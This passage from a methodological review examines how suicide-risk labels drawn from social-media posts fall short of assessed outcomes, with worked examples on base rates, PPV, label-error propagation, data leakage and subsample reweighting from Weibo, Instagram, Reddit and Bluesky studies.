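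Educated men were overrepresented among the survey's volunteers compared with Weibo users as a whole. Both the posting and the distress were self-reported, so people willing to admit one may be more willing to admit the other. Still, the results count against a common complaint in the Chinese press at the time that many such posts were hoaxes. Newspapers had called such posts hoaxes when police searched for a user and found them alive and unharmed. As Cheng and colleagues argue, a person who does not act on a post may still be in serious distress.

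Suicide-related internet use is a less clear sign of higher risk among people who are already at risk. *A Preliminary Investigation of Going Online for Suicide-Related Reasons* surveyed 90 adults with recent suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Those who went online for these reasons had more frequent suicidal thoughts than those who did not, and were more likely to disclose them, but the two groups did not differ in the likelihood of a future attempt.

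### Why correlations between tweets and deaths do not validate labels

Several teams have compared tweets with suicide deaths across regions. Wang and colleagues trained a model on hand-labelled tweets, applied it to 62 million Japanese tweets from 2013 to 2022, and compared the results with official records. The correlation between tweets and deaths was 0.70 across 1,848 cities and city districts and 0.95 across Japan's 47 prefectures, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The review *E-Health Interventions for Suicide Prevention* describes a similar study in which Jashinsky and colleagues found a strong correlation across US states.

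City size could produce much of the Japanese result. Wang and colleagues compared raw counts of tweets and deaths because they had no totals for residents or tweets in each city. Those counts would rise together even if people who post were no more likely to die by suicide than their neighbours. For example, if one person in 10,000 writes a flagged tweet each year and 15 in 100,000 die by suicide, a city of a million people has 100 flagged tweets and 150 deaths, and a town of 100,000 has 10 flagged tweets and 15 deaths. Across places of different sizes with these same rates, the correlation between tweets and deaths would be a perfect 1.0.

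The researchers did check population density, which was mostly weakly related to either count. But density is a poor stand-in for population size, since a spread-out city can have many residents. The study also had very few usable tweets, because only 23,815 of the 62 million came with a location, or about 13 per city over ten years.

Jashinsky and colleagues used age-adjusted suicide data, which should largely remove the effect of population size. But even perfect rates would not show that the people who posted were the people who died. In a region with high unemployment, more young people might tweet about despair while more older men die by suicide. Tweets and suicides would then be correlated across regions even if none of the people who died had ever posted. Inferring something about individuals from a pattern among groups is called the ecological fallacy.

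Age differences of this kind appear in Japan. Fahey, Boo and Ueda, in *Covariance in diurnal patterns of suicide-related expressions on Twitter*, compared the times of day when people tweeted a Japanese phrase meaning "I want to disappear" with the times of day when people died by suicide. The two patterns were positively correlated for deaths at ages 15 to 44 but negatively correlated for deaths at 45 and over, a difference that combining all deaths would hide.

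Correlations over time between suicide-related posts and suicides have a similar weakness, because news can affect both. Metzler and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found the strongest evidence of a harmful media effect for reports of celebrity suicides, after which suicides increase. A celebrity's suicide can therefore lead to many tweets from people who are not at risk and more deaths among people who tweet nothing. In England, widely publicised celebrity suicides probably account for the visible peaks in tweets that a classifier had labelled as suicidal ideation or condolence, according to *Multi-class machine classification of suicide-related communication on Twitter*.

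Posts about finding life painful can surge after news that isn't about suicide. Tsuno, Arimoto and colleagues, in *Expressions of "Ikizurasa" in Posts on X (Formerly Twitter) in Japan*, counted posts in 2023 that used a Japanese term for this feeling. The daily average was 3,835, but the count reached 26,063 on 29 April, the day after a newspaper interview with a politician about discrimination against minorities. A smaller peak followed a celebrity's complaint about the lack of English on train tickets.

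Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that more people died by suicide on days with more suicide-related tweets, with about 0.6 extra deaths for every 10,000 extra tweets. Few of those tweets were personal stories of suicidal thoughts, so the number of tweets can rise and fall with deaths even though most of the people posting are writing about something else.

The monthly correlation in Japan also depended on whether retweets were counted. Wang and colleagues divided the number of risk tweets by the number of all tweets. With the same risk tweets, the correlation was 0.53 when the total included retweets and 0.36 when it did not. Comparing tweets with deaths one month later gave a higher correlation, 0.65, which the researchers see as a possible early warning. This might help a health agency decide when to run a campaign. But the researchers also write that the tweets might not reflect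 users' actual suicidal intentions, and that linking the two was beyond their study. Validating the tweets as labels for individual users would require finding out how those users were doing.

### Asking flagged users on Weibo

In *Proactive Suicide Prevention Online (PSPO)*, a Chinese team (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) contacted the people its model had flagged. The team studied comments under a post by a blogger who died by suicide in 2012. People with suicidal thoughts had come to gather on her page, which had received more than 1.3 million comments by July 2018. Five psychology postgraduates labelled 27,007 comments from April 2017 and judged that 10% showed suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

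Their definition of an attempt was much stricter than the one in *RSD-15K* and would exclude Nora's post. They used the label if the person had made an attempt in the past two weeks and was still suicidal, or might carry out a plan within the next week or two.

In the year from July 2017, the model flagged 24,727 of 387,823 comments. The researchers sent private messages to all 12,486 users who had written them, offering support, details of hotlines and hospitals, a questionnaire, and a conversation with a counsellor. Of these users, 44% responded in some way. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Transition from Depression to Suicidal Attempt in Young Adults*, report that 4,318 people (35%) completed the assessment, but the original report's main results come from 1,403 valid responses. Of those respondents, 1,259 (90%) reported suicidal ideation. Their average score on the PHQ-9, a depression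 questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, was 17.4, or moderately severe.

The 90% figure is based on an assessed outcome, but the valid responses cover only 11% of the people who received a message. The share of all flagged users with suicidal ideation would be 10% if none of the other 11,083 had it and 99% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but applying the 90% to everyone requires assuming that the people who answered were like those who did not.

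The 90% figure may be too high, because the message offered help with suicidal thoughts, and someone who had recovered, or whom the model had misclassified, had little reason to fill in an unpaid questionnaire. It could also be too low, because some people in the worst condition may not have had the energy to reply. The first effect seems more likely to be the larger one, but this is a guess, and a follow-up of people who ignored the message would give much better evidence.

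Even if every recipient had responded, the study could not have shown how much the model added, because the researchers messaged only flagged users. On a page where suicidal people gather, many of the unflagged commenters might have reported suicidal ideation too. A fairer test would have sent the same questionnaire to a random sample of unflagged commenters. A model that searches all of Weibo would also be unlikely to get close to 90%, because the base rate there is far lower.

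The project looks more convincing as a way of offering help. Just over half (52%) of the people with valid responses had not sought help before, and 69% found the approach acceptable. The label does not have to be very accurate for this purpose, because an unnecessary message with a hotline number probably does little harm to most people.

### People at risk who do not post about it

A label based on posts can identify only people who write something that reveals their risk. Brown, Bendig and colleagues (2019), in *Can acute suicidality be predicted by Instagram data?*, studied young German-speaking users who had posted pictures of their own self-injury. They approached 100 users at random from a larger data set and interviewed 59 by private chat. Of these, 52 had at some point seriously considered suicide.

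Only 13 of the 52 Instagram users (25%) said they had ever announced a planned suicide there. Since 28 had attempted suicide, at least 15 had made an attempt without ever announcing one on Instagram. Some of those attempts may have happened before they joined, and people who had hinted at suicidal thoughts without announcing a plan would have answered no. Young people who don't share their self-injury publicly, as these users did, are probably even less likely to announce a plan.

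The researchers then tested whether less obvious features of the posts differed between people with current and past suicidal ideation. On the day of the interview, 25 of the 52 had current ideation and 27 had only past ideation. A program counted certain kinds of words in their captions from the previous four weeks, including first-person pronouns, emotional words and reasoning words such as "because". None of the counts differed reliably between the groups. Negative emotion words made up 7.0% of the caption text for people with current ideation and 7.9% for the others, a small difference in the opposite direction from what the researchers had expected. The number of followers, pictures and comments did not distinguish the groups either.

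The interviews distinguished the two groups better than the captions did. Negative emotion words made up 1.95% of what people with current ideation wrote in the interviews and 1.57% of what the others wrote. At the best cut-off, a model using this measure had a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of about 57%, but Brown and colleagues tested it on the same people they had used to build it, which tends to overstate a model's accuracy. The interviews worked better partly because the interviewer asked directly about suicidal thoughts, so people who were having them had more distressing things to report.

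With only 52 people, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in the captions. Counting words also ignores the pictures, which the researchers suggest may be more informative. But everyone in the sample had posted pictures of self-injury, so a label based on those would have marked all 52 as at risk, including the 27 who had no suicidal ideation that day.

Studies that start from people who died by suicide could show how many had posted beforehand, if they cover all such deaths in an area. For *Suicide on Facebook*, Soron and Islam (2020) searched news sites, Google and Facebook for people in Bangladesh who had died by suicide after posting about it or while streaming live, and confirmed 19 cases. They also cite an estimate of more than 10,000 suicide deaths a year in the country, but dividing 19 by that estimate wouldn't show what share of people had posted, because a death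 without a dramatic post is much less likely to make the news. Finding that share would require a coroner's files or a national register, linked to the social media accounts of everyone who died.

Wang and colleagues mention stigma, fear of losing one's autonomy and fear that others will overreact as reasons people keep quiet about suicidal thoughts. These also keep people from telling a clinician. In Bangladesh, attempting suicide is a criminal offence. Soron and Islam suggest that this makes people afraid to talk about suicidal thoughts, yet some of these people still felt able to write about their thoughts on Facebook. Other people may tell a doctor and post nothing.

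Some people write about their distress without mentioning suicide. The phrase Fahey and colleagues studied, a wish to disappear, may express suicidal ideation or embarrassment after a bad day. Adding such phrases to a keyword list would raise sensitivity by catching some people who never mention suicide, but it would also lower specificity, as the posts about train tickets in Japan suggest. A human reader with more context can do better than a keyword list, but cannot detect suicidal thoughts in a post that gives no hint of them.

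### When a post was written

Suicidal thoughts come and go, so a post written on one date may not reflect its author's state on another. Suppose a man has suicidal thoughts for two weeks in March, writes about them once, and has none for the rest of the year. The label "suicidal" is correct on 14 days out of 365, or about 4% of the year. If a researcher downloads his post in October and treats the label as his current state, the label is wrong even if every annotator understood the post. A researcher could just as easily make the opposite error and put him in the comparison group because of a cheerful post from February, which doesn't show the crisis in March.

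Many studies compare posts with assessments that cover a different period. Cheng and colleagues asked about posts over the past 12 months and compared them with a questionnaire completed on one day, so some people who had posted may have been unwell when they wrote and better when they answered. That would make posts look less informative than they were at the time. The Instagram study is better because it compared recent captions with suicidal ideation on a known day, although someone's state can change several times even in four weeks.

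The same expression may also mean different things at different hours, since Fahey and colleagues found that the words surrounding their Japanese phrase changed over the course of the day. Wang and colleagues counted fewer risk tweets between 1 and 5 a.m. than in the late afternoon and speculated that this partly reflects actual suicide risk. They also mention a simpler explanation, that most people are asleep then.

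A date written in a post is not reliable either. About 16% of the people in the Bangladeshi cases had named a tentative day for their suicide, and all of them died after that day. Someone who checked on them the morning after the named day might have decided the threat was empty. This is the mistake behind the "hoax" reports in China, and it would also affect a study that followed people for only a day or two after a post.

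### Age, sex, language and platform

Social media data include few older people. In Japan in 2023, 66% of teenagers and 82% of people in their twenties used X, much higher rates than among older generations. Tsuno and colleagues report that, among users who wrote about finding life painful, 11% of the men and 3% of the women were aged 50 or over, although the researchers could not verify anyone's age. A model's training data may therefore contain no examples of how people over 80, the group with the highest suicide rate in the United States, write about suicidal thoughts, if they write about them online at all.

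Differences by sex depend heavily on how researchers find people. In the Weibo survey, similar shares of men (12%) and women (13%) had told others on the site that they wanted to kill themselves. But 41 of the 47 Instagram users who gave their sex were female, and most of the 247 Weibo users whom Liu and colleagues analysed after the outreach were young single women. In the Bangladeshi news reports, about four in five of those who died were male. A model trained on one of these groups could learn how that group writes and do worse on another.

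On Weibo, 18% of people with vocational education or less had posted about wanting to kill themselves, compared with 5% of those with a master's degree or higher. Cheng and colleagues suggest that age may explain part of this difference. It could also mean that highly educated people are less willing to post about their suicidal thoughts, in which case a label based on post content would miss more of those at risk in this group.

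Keyword lists do not transfer well between languages. Wang and colleagues had to drop some English terms that did not fit Japan. Someone translating an English list would probably not think to add the Japanese phrases for wanting to disappear and for finding life painful. Even within Japanese, Sueki's two phrases had different links with past attempts, so useful information is lost if a label counts them as equivalent.

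People also use different sites for different things. In the Weibo survey, those who wrote blogs or used forums more often were more likely to have posted about suicide on Weibo, while how often they used Weibo made little difference. Cheng and colleagues therefore suggest looking at a person's posts on several sites before judging their risk. Most data sets come from one site, so a user who wrote about wanting to die only on another site goes into the comparison group.

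## How labelling errors become false predictions

Researchers can count the people a content label misclassifies only if they have both the label and an assessed outcome for the same people. Few data sets include both. *Mental Health Risk Detection From Social Media Text Data*, a scoping review of 136 studies, found that researchers most often take labels from a platform or community and seldom validate them clinically.

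The Weibo survey discussed above is an exception. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2017) reanalysed it in *Assessing Suicide Risk and Emotional Distress in Chinese Social Media*, this time using a questionnaire score for suicide risk and the public posts that respondents let them download.

### Posting and measured risk among Weibo users

The tables in the paper cover 976 people (the text says 974), all of whom had posted at least once in the previous 12 months. They filled in the Suicide Probability Scale, and Cheng and colleagues counted a score of 80 or more as high risk. Of the 976, 117 said they had told others on Weibo in the past year that they wanted to kill themselves, 190 had a high score, and 51 were in both groups. Subtraction gives the rest:

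| | High score | Lower score | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Told others on Weibo | 51 | 66 | 117 |
| Did not | 139 | 720 | 859 |
| Total | 190 | 786 | 976 |

If a researcher labels the 117 as at risk and everyone else as not at risk, the label detects a high score with a sensitivity of 27% (51 of 190), a specificity of 92% (720 of 786) and a PPV of 44% (51 of 117). More than half of the "at risk" labels are wrong, and nearly three-quarters of the high scorers end up in the comparison group.

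The label carries information, since 44% of those who had told others scored high, compared with 16% of those who had not. But the second group is so much larger that it contains most of the high scorers. The label is right for 79% of respondents, while labelling nobody would be right for 81%.

These figures are only a rough guide to how a real content label would perform. Respondents reported their own posting, and the question covered private messages and group chats. A researcher with access only to public posts would miss some of the 117, so the sensitivity of a real label is probably lower. Mistakes in reading the posts would add more errors. The outcome is also a questionnaire score, not a clinician's judgement or a later attempt. With only 117 people in the top row, the 95% confidence interval for the PPV runs from about 35% to 53%.

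### Perfect agreement with the wrong outcome

A model trained on this label would treat the 139 high scorers in the bottom row as examples of how people not at risk write. If it learned the label perfectly, it would flag only the 117 people who had told others, and its AUC against the label would be 1.0.

Scored against the questionnaire, the same model would have an AUC of about 0.59. There are 190 × 786 = 149,340 pairs of a high scorer and a lower scorer. The model ranks the high scorer first in 36,720 pairs and the lower scorer first in 9,174. In the other 103,446 it gives both people the same output, and each tie counts as half. For a model that only flags or does not flag, the sum simplifies to the average of sensitivity and specificity:

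AUC = (0.268 + 0.916) / 2 ≈ 0.59

A model that gives graded scores would have an AUC of 1.0 against the label as long as it ranked all 117 people labelled positive above all 859 labelled negative. Its AUC against risk measured by the questionnaire could still be anywhere from 0.25, which is worse than guessing, to 0.94, which is very good, depending on how it ordered people within each group.

Errors in the label can also make a good model look bad. Imagine a second model that detects high scores with a true sensitivity and specificity of 80%. Suppose too that its errors are independent of the label's, meaning that among people with the same true status, it is no more likely to be wrong about those whom the label misclassifies. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives formulas for how such a model will appear to perform.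 With D true cases, N non-cases, and Se and Sp for the sensitivity and specificity of the label (L) and the model (M):

Apparent sensitivity = [D × Se(L) × Se(M) + N × (1 − Sp(L)) × (1 − Sp(M))] / [D × Se(L) + N × (1 − Sp(L))]

Apparent specificity = [D × (1 − Se(L)) × (1 − Se(M)) + N × Sp(L) × Sp(M)] / [D × (1 − Se(L)) + N × Sp(L)]

Of the 117 people with a positive label, the model flags 80% of the 51 high scorers and 20% of the 66 others, or 54 in all, so its apparent sensitivity is 54/117, or 46%. Of the 859 with a negative label, it leaves 20% of the 139 high scorers and 80% of the 720 others unflagged, or 604 in all, so its apparent specificity is 604/859, or 70%.

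| Model | Outcome used for scoring | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Copies the label | Label | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copies the label | Questionnaire | 27% | 92% | 44% |
| Independent errors | Label | 46% | 70% | 17% |
| Independent errors | Questionnaire | 80% | 80% | 49% |

Researchers who compared the two models by how well they predicted the label would choose the first, although it misses 139 of the 190 high scorers and the second misses 38.

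### Shared text and random noise

Label errors can raise or lower a classifier's apparent performance. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) simulated label errors that were either independent of the classifier's errors or correlated with them. The classifier's true sensitivity and specificity were 80%. In one example, 100 of 1,000 cases were positive, and the reference standard had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. When the errors were independent, the classifier's apparent sensitivity fell to 50%. When both made mistakes on the same cases, apparent sensitivity rose to 94%, and apparent PPV was 65% instead of the true 31%. Independent label errors always lower apparent sensitivity and specificity for a classifier that is better than chance, but they can raise or lower apparent PPV.

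Foody also tested a classifier that was no better than chance. When it shared the errors in 30% of the reference labels, it scored up to 0.65 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 means no skill and 1 means perfect classification.

Sherwin writes that it is reasonable to assume errors are independent if the test and the reference standard work by different mechanisms. A blood test and a scan might meet this condition, but a model and an annotator who read the same post do not, because words that mislead one, such as Nora's mention of her past attempt, can also mislead the other.

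Chhetri, Dutta and Das (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky*, used the language model Llama-3-8B to label posts from Bluesky, a social network similar to X. They trained smaller models on these labels and had two people with computing backgrounds check a sample. On posts about mental health in general, the best small model reproduced Llama's labels with an F1 of 0.905. But Llama's labels had an F1 of 0.431 against the human checkers' labels, because Llama marked 61% of the checked posts as personal disclosures and the checkers marked 17%. Many of Llama's false positives were awareness campaigns, messages of support and metaphors. Because these errors follow a pattern, the small models could learn them.

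The suicide labels were better, with an F1 of 0.699 against the readers' labels. Most of Llama's errors were missed posts, often short ones or ones that expressed a wish to die indirectly. Chhetri and colleagues state that their models' scores measure consistency with Llama's labels and have no clinical meaning.

Random errors in training labels do less harm than systematic ones. If an annotator sometimes clicks the wrong button, the mistakes are unrelated to the post's wording, and a model with enough examples can still learn the pattern in the correct labels. It may then be more accurate than the labels used to score it. But a model cannot average out an error that annotators make every time a certain kind of post appears.

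### Lower base rates and balanced data sets

The PPV of 44% also depends on an unusually high base rate, because 19% of the Weibo respondents had a high score. For another population, the formula is:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

If an outcome affects 2% of people, 200 out of 10,000 have it. That rate is between the shares of US adults reporting an attempt (0.9%) and serious suicidal thoughts (5.3%) in 2025. A label with 27% sensitivity correctly flags 54 of the 200, but it also wrongly flags about 823 of the other 9,800. The PPV is therefore 54/877, or about 6%. The false-prediction rate rises from 56% to 94%, although the label is no worse at telling the two groups apart.

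This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, which they may not. In a less distressed population, fewer non-cases would probably write about wanting to die, so specificity would rise. If it rose to 96%, the PPV would be 12%. Cases might also be milder and less likely to post, which would lower sensitivity. Most flags would be wrong under any of these assumptions.

In many data sets, the outcome is far more common than it really is. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) uses 231,998 Reddit posts, half from r/SuicideWatch and half from r/teenagers. *A comparative analysis of machine learning, deep learning, and ensemble learning models* cites a model with 95% accuracy on a Reddit data set of about 232,000 posts, probably the same one. If all the labels are correct and the model is 95% accurate for both cases and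 non-cases, 95% of its flags are right in a balanced data set, but only 28% are right at a base rate of 2%.

Balancing the classes is a legitimate way to give a model enough examples of a rare class. It doesn't by itself distort sensitivity or specificity if the researcher samples each class at random, but PPV, accuracy, F1 and the model's probabilities will not carry over to a population with a different base rate. If half the training examples are cases, an output of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. To adjust for a base rate of 2%, a researcher multiplies those odds by 2/98, which gives a probability of about 16%. Anyone who reads the uncorrected 90% as a user's risk will badly overestimate it.

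### Comparison groups that are too easy

Researchers can also inflate a model's performance score by leaving out the people who are hardest to classify. Cheng and colleagues criticise an earlier study, *Identifying Chinese Microblog Users With High Suicide Probability* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2015), for this. Its model separated Weibo users with very high questionnaire scores from those with very low ones, and the study excluded everyone in between.

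Testing a model without the people who have middling scores can make it look much more accurate than it would be in real use, where those people are included. Suppose a model's output has a correlation of 0.5 with a questionnaire score, and both follow a bell curve. Its AUC is about 0.75 when it has to separate the top fifth of scorers from everyone else, and about 0.87 when it only has to separate them from the bottom fifth.

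The choice of forum often makes suicidal and non-suicidal posts easy to tell apart. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026) compares posts from r/SuicideWatch with posts from communities that include r/bipolar and r/socialanxiety, but also r/confidence and r/geopolitics. Two coders read all 37,821 posts, so the labels don't rest on forum membership alone. Yet their definition of "non-suicidal" includes casual conversation about politics, sports and holidays. A model can correctly classify a post about a border dispute by recognising its topic, without learning anything about who is at risk. The suicidal posts were also generally shorter and contained fewer links and hashtags, so a model can use cues that have even less to do with the author's state of mind.

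The comparison between r/SuicideWatch and r/teenagers has the same weakness. A model that learned only to recognise posts from r/SuicideWatch would do very well on this comparison. But it would flag almost everyone on r/SuicideWatch, so it would be little help to moderators there who might want to know whom to answer first.

Deleting words that might give away the label and testing a model again is one way to find out what it has learned. *Anxiety Detection on Social Media* (Huynh and Pham, 2026) did this with posts labelled by the forum they came from (r/Anxiety, r/depression, r/bipolar or r/SuicideWatch). The words "suicide" or "suicidal" appeared in 43.5% of the r/SuicideWatch posts. Huynh and Pham deleted the names of all four conditions from the test posts, and the average F1 across the forums fell for all five models they tested this way. The largest drop, from 0.713 to 0.524, was in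 a small language model trained on the forum labels. Its F1 for r/SuicideWatch posts fell by 0.18.

A model can also score well without obvious keywords. In a similar test, *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) reports that masking condition names lowered a model's F1 for suicidal ideation only from 0.969 to 0.965. The model could still have used other vocabulary, since a much simpler classifier based on weighted word counts reached 0.95 on the same class. A deletion test can expose a model that relies on a particular word, but passing the test is not evidence that the model measures risk.

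Some errors in the 2019 Reddit competition fit this explanation. Zirikly and colleagues found that a number of false positives were users asking for advice about a friend or relative. The human raters had noticed that someone else was in crisis, but the models probably flagged these users because they wrote about suicide.

### Leakage of the labelling post

Leakage occurs when a model's inputs contain information it would not have in real use. With content labels, the most direct form is to label a user because of a post and then include that post in the inputs. If a researcher counts a woman as a case because she wrote that she had attempted suicide, and gives the model her whole posting history, the model can identify her from that sentence alone. The result is little evidence that it could have identified her a month earlier.

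Whether this counts as a mistake depends on what the model is for. In one task of the 2019 competition, systems saw the same r/SuicideWatch posts that the raters had read, which is a fair test of sorting posts on that forum. Another task simulated screening people who had not mentioned a problem, so the organisers removed posts from r/SuicideWatch and other mental health forums. The best official macro F1 was 0.481 on the sorting task and 0.268 on the screening task.

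The whole drop can't be attributed to the missing posts, because the second task also added 124 control users to the test set and left the "no risk" class, which systems had found fairly easy, out of its average. The same team won both tasks, and its F1 for "severe" users hardly changed (0.543 and 0.527). Everyday posts therefore contained some clues to how raters would judge a user's r/SuicideWatch posts, but it remained unknown whether the raters had judged the users correctly.

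*How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (2026) compares Reddit users' language before and after they disclose a condition. It removes the disclosure that identified each user but notes that others may remain in the timeline. For a model meant to detect people before they disclose, a researcher would also have to search the whole history for earlier disclosures and discard everything written after the date of prediction, because a later post, such as one about leaving hospital, would reveal the outcome the model is supposed to predict.

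Leakage can also occur between training and test data. If a user's posts appear in both, a model can learn to link that person's hobbies or turns of phrase to the right label. Keeping all of a user's posts in the same set prevents this, and removing duplicates deals with copied text. García-Martínez and colleagues list possible leakage and poor separation between development and testing among the common problems in the studies they reviewed.

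On the Bluesky suicide labels, one model had an F1 of 0.769 when Chhetri and colleagues trained it on 70% of the posts and tested it on the rest. Its F1 rose to 0.916 with five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on 80% of the posts and tests on a different 20% each time. They suggest that the model benefited from more training data. The gain seems large for another tenth of the posts, so it is worth checking for other possible causes, such as leakage between the folds, which the paper does not test for.

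### A Weibo classifier scored against the questionnaire

Cheng and colleagues avoided several of these problems when they built their own classifier. They kept respondents with middling scores, kept the survey's base rate, and used the questionnaire as the outcome. A program calculated the share of each person's words in each of 71 categories, such as pronouns, work and death. A learning algorithm then used these shares and the total word count to separate high scorers from the rest. To test the classifier, the researchers trained it on all but one respondent, classified that person, and repeated this for every respondent.

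In the full sample, the classifier had an AUC of 0.48 for a high suicide risk score (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.53), no better than guessing. At the reported cut-off, its sensitivity was 64% and its specificity was 32%. By those figures, just under 19% of the people it flagged had a high score, about the same share as in the whole sample.

The researchers then restricted the analysis to the 117 people who had told others on Weibo that they wanted to kill themselves. The AUC rose to 0.61, with a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 58%. (The review by García-Martínez and colleagues transposes the last two figures.) This is weak evidence that the classifier works in this group, because the confidence interval runs from 0.51 to 0.72 and the table reports nine such tests, so a result this good could easily be due to chance. The classifier would also find only about 33 of the survey's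 190 high scorers, because the restriction excludes 139 of them and the classifier detects only 65% of the remaining 51.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the improvement to the higher base rate among these 117 people, but this is doubtful because AUC does not depend on the base rate. A rare outcome can make training harder, but the full sample had nearly four times as many high scorers to learn from. The improvement may instead have occurred because high scorers who tell others about their suicidal thoughts write differently from those who don't. The word counts give this some support, since words about death were associated with severe stress but not with a high suicide risk score. The researchers suggest that users at high risk may express their thoughts less directly in public.

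Word categories are a crude summary of a person's writing, so the poor result does not show that posts contain no useful information. But it is a better estimate of this classifier's value than a high score on a content label would have been.

### Correcting scores with an assessed subsample

Researchers who already have thousands of content labels can interview a random subsample of users instead of assessing everyone, and use the answers to estimate how the model performs on the rest. The calculation below uses invented figures for 10,000 users, divided into four groups by their label and the model's prediction.

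| Content label | Model | Users | Interviewed | Ideation at interview | Estimated cases in group |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | Flags | 900 | 200 | 60 | 270 |
| Negative | Flags | 300 | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Positive | Does not flag | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Negative | Does not flag | 8,700 | 300 | 6 | 174 |

Against the content label, the model has a sensitivity of 90% (900 of 1,000) and a PPV of 75% (900 of 1,200). In the interviews, 30% of those sampled from the first group had suicidal ideation, which suggests 270 cases among all 900 members. The same calculation for each group gives an estimated total of 494 cases. The model flagged 300 of these, so its estimated sensitivity is 61% and its estimated PPV is 25% (300 of 1,200).

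The last step, multiplying each group's share by its full size, is called reweighting. It is needed because the researchers did not interview the groups in proportion to their size. The last group makes up 87% of users but only 43% of the interviews. If the researchers pooled all 700 interviews without reweighting, they would count too few missed cases and get a sensitivity of 73%.

Reweighting the Bluesky sample to match the full collection raises Llama's estimated sensitivity from 55% to 73%. In the sample of 276 posts, readers agreed with 36 of the 38 that Llama had labelled as suicidal and found 29 suicidal posts among the 238 it had labelled as not suicidal. Llama therefore caught 36 of the 65 suicidal posts in the sample. Positive labels were nearly twice as common in the full collection, which had 2,180 positive and 6,166 negative labels. Applying the sample's rates to those totals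 gives about 2,065 correctly labelled suicidal posts and 751 missed ones, assuming the checked posts were a random sample of each label. Both sensitivity figures measure agreement with readers' judgements of posts, and estimating how accurately the labels identify suicidal people would require assessing the people themselves.

The largest group usually determines how many interviews the researchers need. In the invented example, 6 of the 300 people interviewed in the last group (2%) had ideation, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9% to 4.3%. Across the group's 8,700 users, that is about 80 to 370 missed cases. Even if the other three estimates were exact, the model's sensitivity could be anywhere from 43% to 75%. With 3,000 interviews and the same 2% share, the sensitivity range would narrow to about 55% to 66%. If the researchers found no cases among 300 people, a true share of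 up to 1%, or 87 people, would still be plausible.

Estimating positive predictive value (PPV) takes fewer interviews than estimating sensitivity because only flagged users need to be interviewed. That may be why researchers sometimes follow up only those users, but doing so leaves sensitivity unknown.

Refusals are also a problem, as they were in the Chinese outreach project. Reweighting corrects for whom the researchers invite, but not for who agrees to answer. Interviewing 300 randomly chosen people, with repeated efforts to reach all of them, may be more useful than collecting 3,000 answers from volunteers.

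### Corrections without an assessed subsample

If researchers know the label's sensitivity and specificity, they can correct a model's apparent scores. In Sherwin's example, the reference standard has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, and the correction raises a test's sensitivity from 76% to 91% and its specificity from 80% to 86%. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compares two older methods that also need these figures. For a content label, researchers would have to assess people to get the figures or, at best, borrow them from a similar population that has already been assessed.

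Sherwin's correction also assumes that the model's errors are independent of the label's. Applied to the model that copied the Weibo label, it gives a sensitivity of 306% and a specificity of 159%. Both are impossible, so the researcher can at least tell that the assumption is false. A model that shared only some of the label's errors might get a corrected sensitivity of 95%, which would be believable but wrong.

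Researchers can try to estimate the true outcome and the errors together with a statistical model. A label and a model's prediction divide people into four groups, which supply only three independent proportions, but there are seven unknowns: the base rate, two sensitivities, two specificities, and two correlations between the errors, one among cases and one among non-cases. Adding a third test does not solve this. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* notes that the full model for three test results cannot be identified from the data, and makes it workable by assuming, among other things, that the reference standard's errors are independent of the other tests' errors. That assumption may be reasonable for cancer records, but it is hard to defend when all three tests are programs reading the same post.

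Automatic label cleaning has the same limit. A typical program trains a model on the labels, then removes or relabels examples for which the model confidently predicts a different label. This can catch a careless mistake, such as a farewell message labelled as harmless when hundreds of similar ones have the opposite label. But Nora's "Attempt" label follows the annotation rule, as do the labels on similar posts, so the program has no basis for flagging it. Similarly, someone with a suicide plan who posts only about football will look like a correctly labelled non-case.

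More data or a better cleaning program would not change this. Imagine two versions of the Weibo survey with identical posts and labels. In one, 139 of the people who had told nobody on Weibo about suicidal thoughts have a high score, and in the other, none of them do. A program given only the posts and labels will produce the same "clean" labels for both versions, and in at least one version they will be wrong. Researchers can find out which version matches their data only by asking some of those people.

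## Models trained on posts, tested on people who were assessed

In the Chinese outreach project, Liu and colleagues put questions only to users the model had flagged. Two other teams took models trained on content labels and tested them on people who had been assessed regardless of the model's output. The first team studied schizophrenia, so its results are only indirect evidence about suicide, but it compared several kinds of label on the same people. The second tested a model for suicidal ideation.

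### Four schizophrenia models, one set of patients

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, trained three models on Twitter users without examining any of them. Each model used a different group whom the researchers treated as having schizophrenia. The first group was 861 followers of a US charity for people with schizophrenia and their carers, an approach copied from an earlier study that had counted every follower of a particular schizophrenia account as a case. The second was 412 users who had written that they had a diagnosis. The third was 153 users whose statements about a diagnosis two psychiatrists judged genuine after reading each statement and the ten posts before and after it. The comparison groups were Twitter users who had not mentioned schizophrenia and who had similar numbers of posts and followers.

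The researchers trained the fourth model on data from people who had been clinically assessed. Psychiatric departments recruited 88 patients aged 15 to 35, whose diagnoses came from a structured interview and a clinical examination. Another 55 participants were healthy volunteers who had been screened for psychiatric disorders in earlier studies. All participants provided their Facebook or Twitter archives. The training set included 68 patients and 46 volunteers, and the researchers used the other 20 patients and 9 volunteers to test all four models.

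Every model used the same kinds of input: the 500 most common words and short phrases in the training posts, plus about 50 measures such as negative emotion and pronoun use.

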